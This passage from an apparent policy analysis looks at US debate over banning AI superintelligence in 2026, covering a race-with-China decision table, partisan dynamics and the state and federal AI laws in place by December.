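| Chance that China builds it if the US stops | Chance of catastrophe | How many times worse than losing the race a catastrophe must be for stopping to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1% | 594 |
| 90% | 10% | 54 |
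| 100% | 1% or 10% | No number is large enough |

A warning that raises an official's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 10% makes stopping much more attractive, unless the official is certain that China will go ahead, in which case it makes no difference. Campaigners may therefore do more good by showing that an agreement with China is possible than by giving a higher estimate of the danger. The model leaves out a lot, including safety rules that would not slow anyone down and the possibility that one country would build superintelligence more carefully than the other.

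Officials' statements in 2026 give the worry limited support. Trump put the race first, but he also rejected the extinction warning, so he is not an example of the warning persuading someone to race. His later condition on guardrails shows that competition with China can limit the regulation an official will accept. Crane drew the opposite lesson in April, treating the AI race itself as a possible route to destruction. At the same roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, used competition with China to argue for legislation, warning that the US would lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

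Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia of China" could help AI companies justify pushing ahead, and on Fox News he called for international cooperation because an arms race would be disastrous. Sanders and Casar's bill would make international agreements to ban superintelligence a goal of US policy. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details, but even this is a little more hopeful than assuming that China will race whatever happens.

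None of the officials quoted that September said the warnings had made them want to build superintelligence faster. But anyone who did react that way might not say so in public, especially in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so the worry that warnings can have this effect remains plausible.

### How the subject could become partisan

The study of state legislatures by Jacobson and colleagues helps explain both the early agreement and its limits. The researchers identified four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which remedies they propose, who speaks for those remedies, and which existing policy area the subject is attached to. Early supporters of AI laws often avoided such disputes by choosing an area where the parties did not already disagree, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

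Several of these triggers were present in September 2026. Sanders described the problem as "AI oligarchs" building machines beyond human control. That description suits voters who already distrust billionaires, but many Republicans will hear it as an attack on business. Hawley focused on a cyberattack and used a subcommittee that deals with disasters and homeland security. His approach should be easier for other Republicans to support.

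The remedies also differed. A ban enforced by a new federal department is likely to revive arguments about the size of government. Audits, technical standards and a kill switch are less likely to do so, and all three had supporters in both parties in Congress.

Academics had often helped to keep state debates bipartisan, so there was a case for inviting Hinton and Tegmark to brief senators. But Sanders invited them, and a Republican might have been more willing to listen if Cruz had done so. Steve Bannon, the right-wing media host, appeared at the same AI conference as Sanders that month, which is encouraging for campaigners. However, both men are populists who dislike big technology companies, so they do not represent everyone politically between them.

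The study's survey of 129 state legislators is a weak basis for predicting any of this, since it predates ChatGPT and few of those invited replied. Its respondents were thinking about subjects such as policing, while Congress in 2026 was considering the risk of extinction, electricity prices and a coming election. The case studies of actual bills are more useful. Most of the politicians who responded to Coxon were expressing general concern and had not yet reached the arguments over strict rules that tend to divide the parties.

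### What had become law by December

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by early December 2026, and there was no sign that the bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had passed either. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked again for a pause and a ban.

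California was quicker, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing a law on AI auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. LaCasse describes two new laws, one requiring the state to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and the other requiring a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires a kill switch. The timing is a coincidence, at least for the legislators, whose session had ended on 31 August.

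Other state laws predate the warnings. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law from July 2026 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

A federal rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in overseas data centres. It is aimed at competition with China and does not require American developers to make their systems safer.
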